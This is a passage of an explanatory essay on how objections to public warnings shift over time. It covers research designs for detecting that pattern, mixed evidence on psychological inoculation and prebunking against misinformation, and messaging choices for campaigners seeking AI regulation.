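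The researchers would have to choose their outcomes before they start. It is better to count moves to the very next objection on the list, which people choosing at random would make only a quarter of the time, than to count every move down the list. Suppose 40 people change their main objection, 20 of them starting from existence and 20 from feasibility. If they all picked a new objection at random, the first 20 would all move down the list because existence is at the top, and about 5 of the others would move down because only urgency is below feasibility. Then about 25 of the 40 would seem to follow the sequence by chance.

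Testing whether feasibility objections become more common before a vote takes a lot of text. If they normally make up 40 percent of claims and rise to 55 percent before a vote, a study needs about 170 independent claims from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. Claims in the same letter tend to be alike, so with five claims per letter and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study would need about 75 letters from each period. Few bills attract that many, so researchers would have to combine several. They would also need disputes over false warnings, for comparison.

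### Preparing audiences for the next objection

Some campaigners want to use the pattern now by telling people which objection to expect next. Psychologists call the general method inoculation or prebunking. It involves warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it, often by showing them a weakened version along with a reply.

The evidence for inoculation is mixed. A review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but 35 of the studies measured the effect immediately, so they provide little evidence about whether it would last through a two-year legislative fight. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. They gave 6,816 people one of six inoculations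 or none, then showed most of them 20 real tweets attacking climate science or policy. The tweets made people feel worse about climate action by about a third of a standard deviation, and the inoculations gave almost no protection.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether it helps to teach people a recurring pattern. The researchers identified the most common persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and taught them to some of 749 American adults. Participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims, some true and some false, on a seven-point scale. The training widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics and by almost nothing for claims about familiar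 ones.

Their briefing included a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. People's belief in true claims was the same with or without it. But when the researchers gave the strategies without the reminder to an AI model playing the part of American adults, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82.

The reminder is especially important for fallback objections. Telling an audience that "next they'll say it costs too much" invites people to dismiss the cost argument before they have heard it, even though some remedies do cost too much. It would be fairer to teach them the five premises, which one each objection denies, and what evidence would settle the dispute. Guo and colleagues tested neither this approach nor forecasts of the next objection.

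Inoculation can also work against people who give warnings. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults ordinary and extreme climate headlines. People who had first watched a short video about emotional manipulation rated the extreme headlines 5.34 for manipulativeness on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.40 among other participants. The two groups' ratings of ordinary headlines barely differed. Those who had watched the video also shared fewer extreme headlines, but were no more or less willing to cut their own emissions.

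AI campaigners face a similar choice of message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages with 1,063 respondents and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about extinction the least. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and suggested that everyday concerns could build support for measures against the larger risks. But if campaigners talk about chatbots and children to win limits on superintelligence, opponents can correctly say that those concerns aren't the main reason for the limits. Campaigners would do better to argue for each measure on the grounds that support it.

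Better evidence may not bring the public to agree. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on an AI safety forum, cited Deborah Guber's 2013 study of American opinion on climate change. As scientists came to agree that people were causing the warming, the post said, roughly half of the public became more skeptical of this. It attributed the skepticism mainly to people's wish to agree with those around them, but said the reasons were unclear. It advised campaigners not to overstate their certainty or treat doubters as idiots, and noted that opinions on AI risk didn't yet follow party lines.

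Once opinions follow party lines, people become suspicious of even ordinary statements. Among participants in the British experiment who hadn't seen the video, those who leaned right rated ordinary climate headlines 4.00 for manipulation, while those who leaned left rated them 2.71. For AI, the sign of polarization to watch for would be a gap in opinion between the parties that widens after each serious incident.
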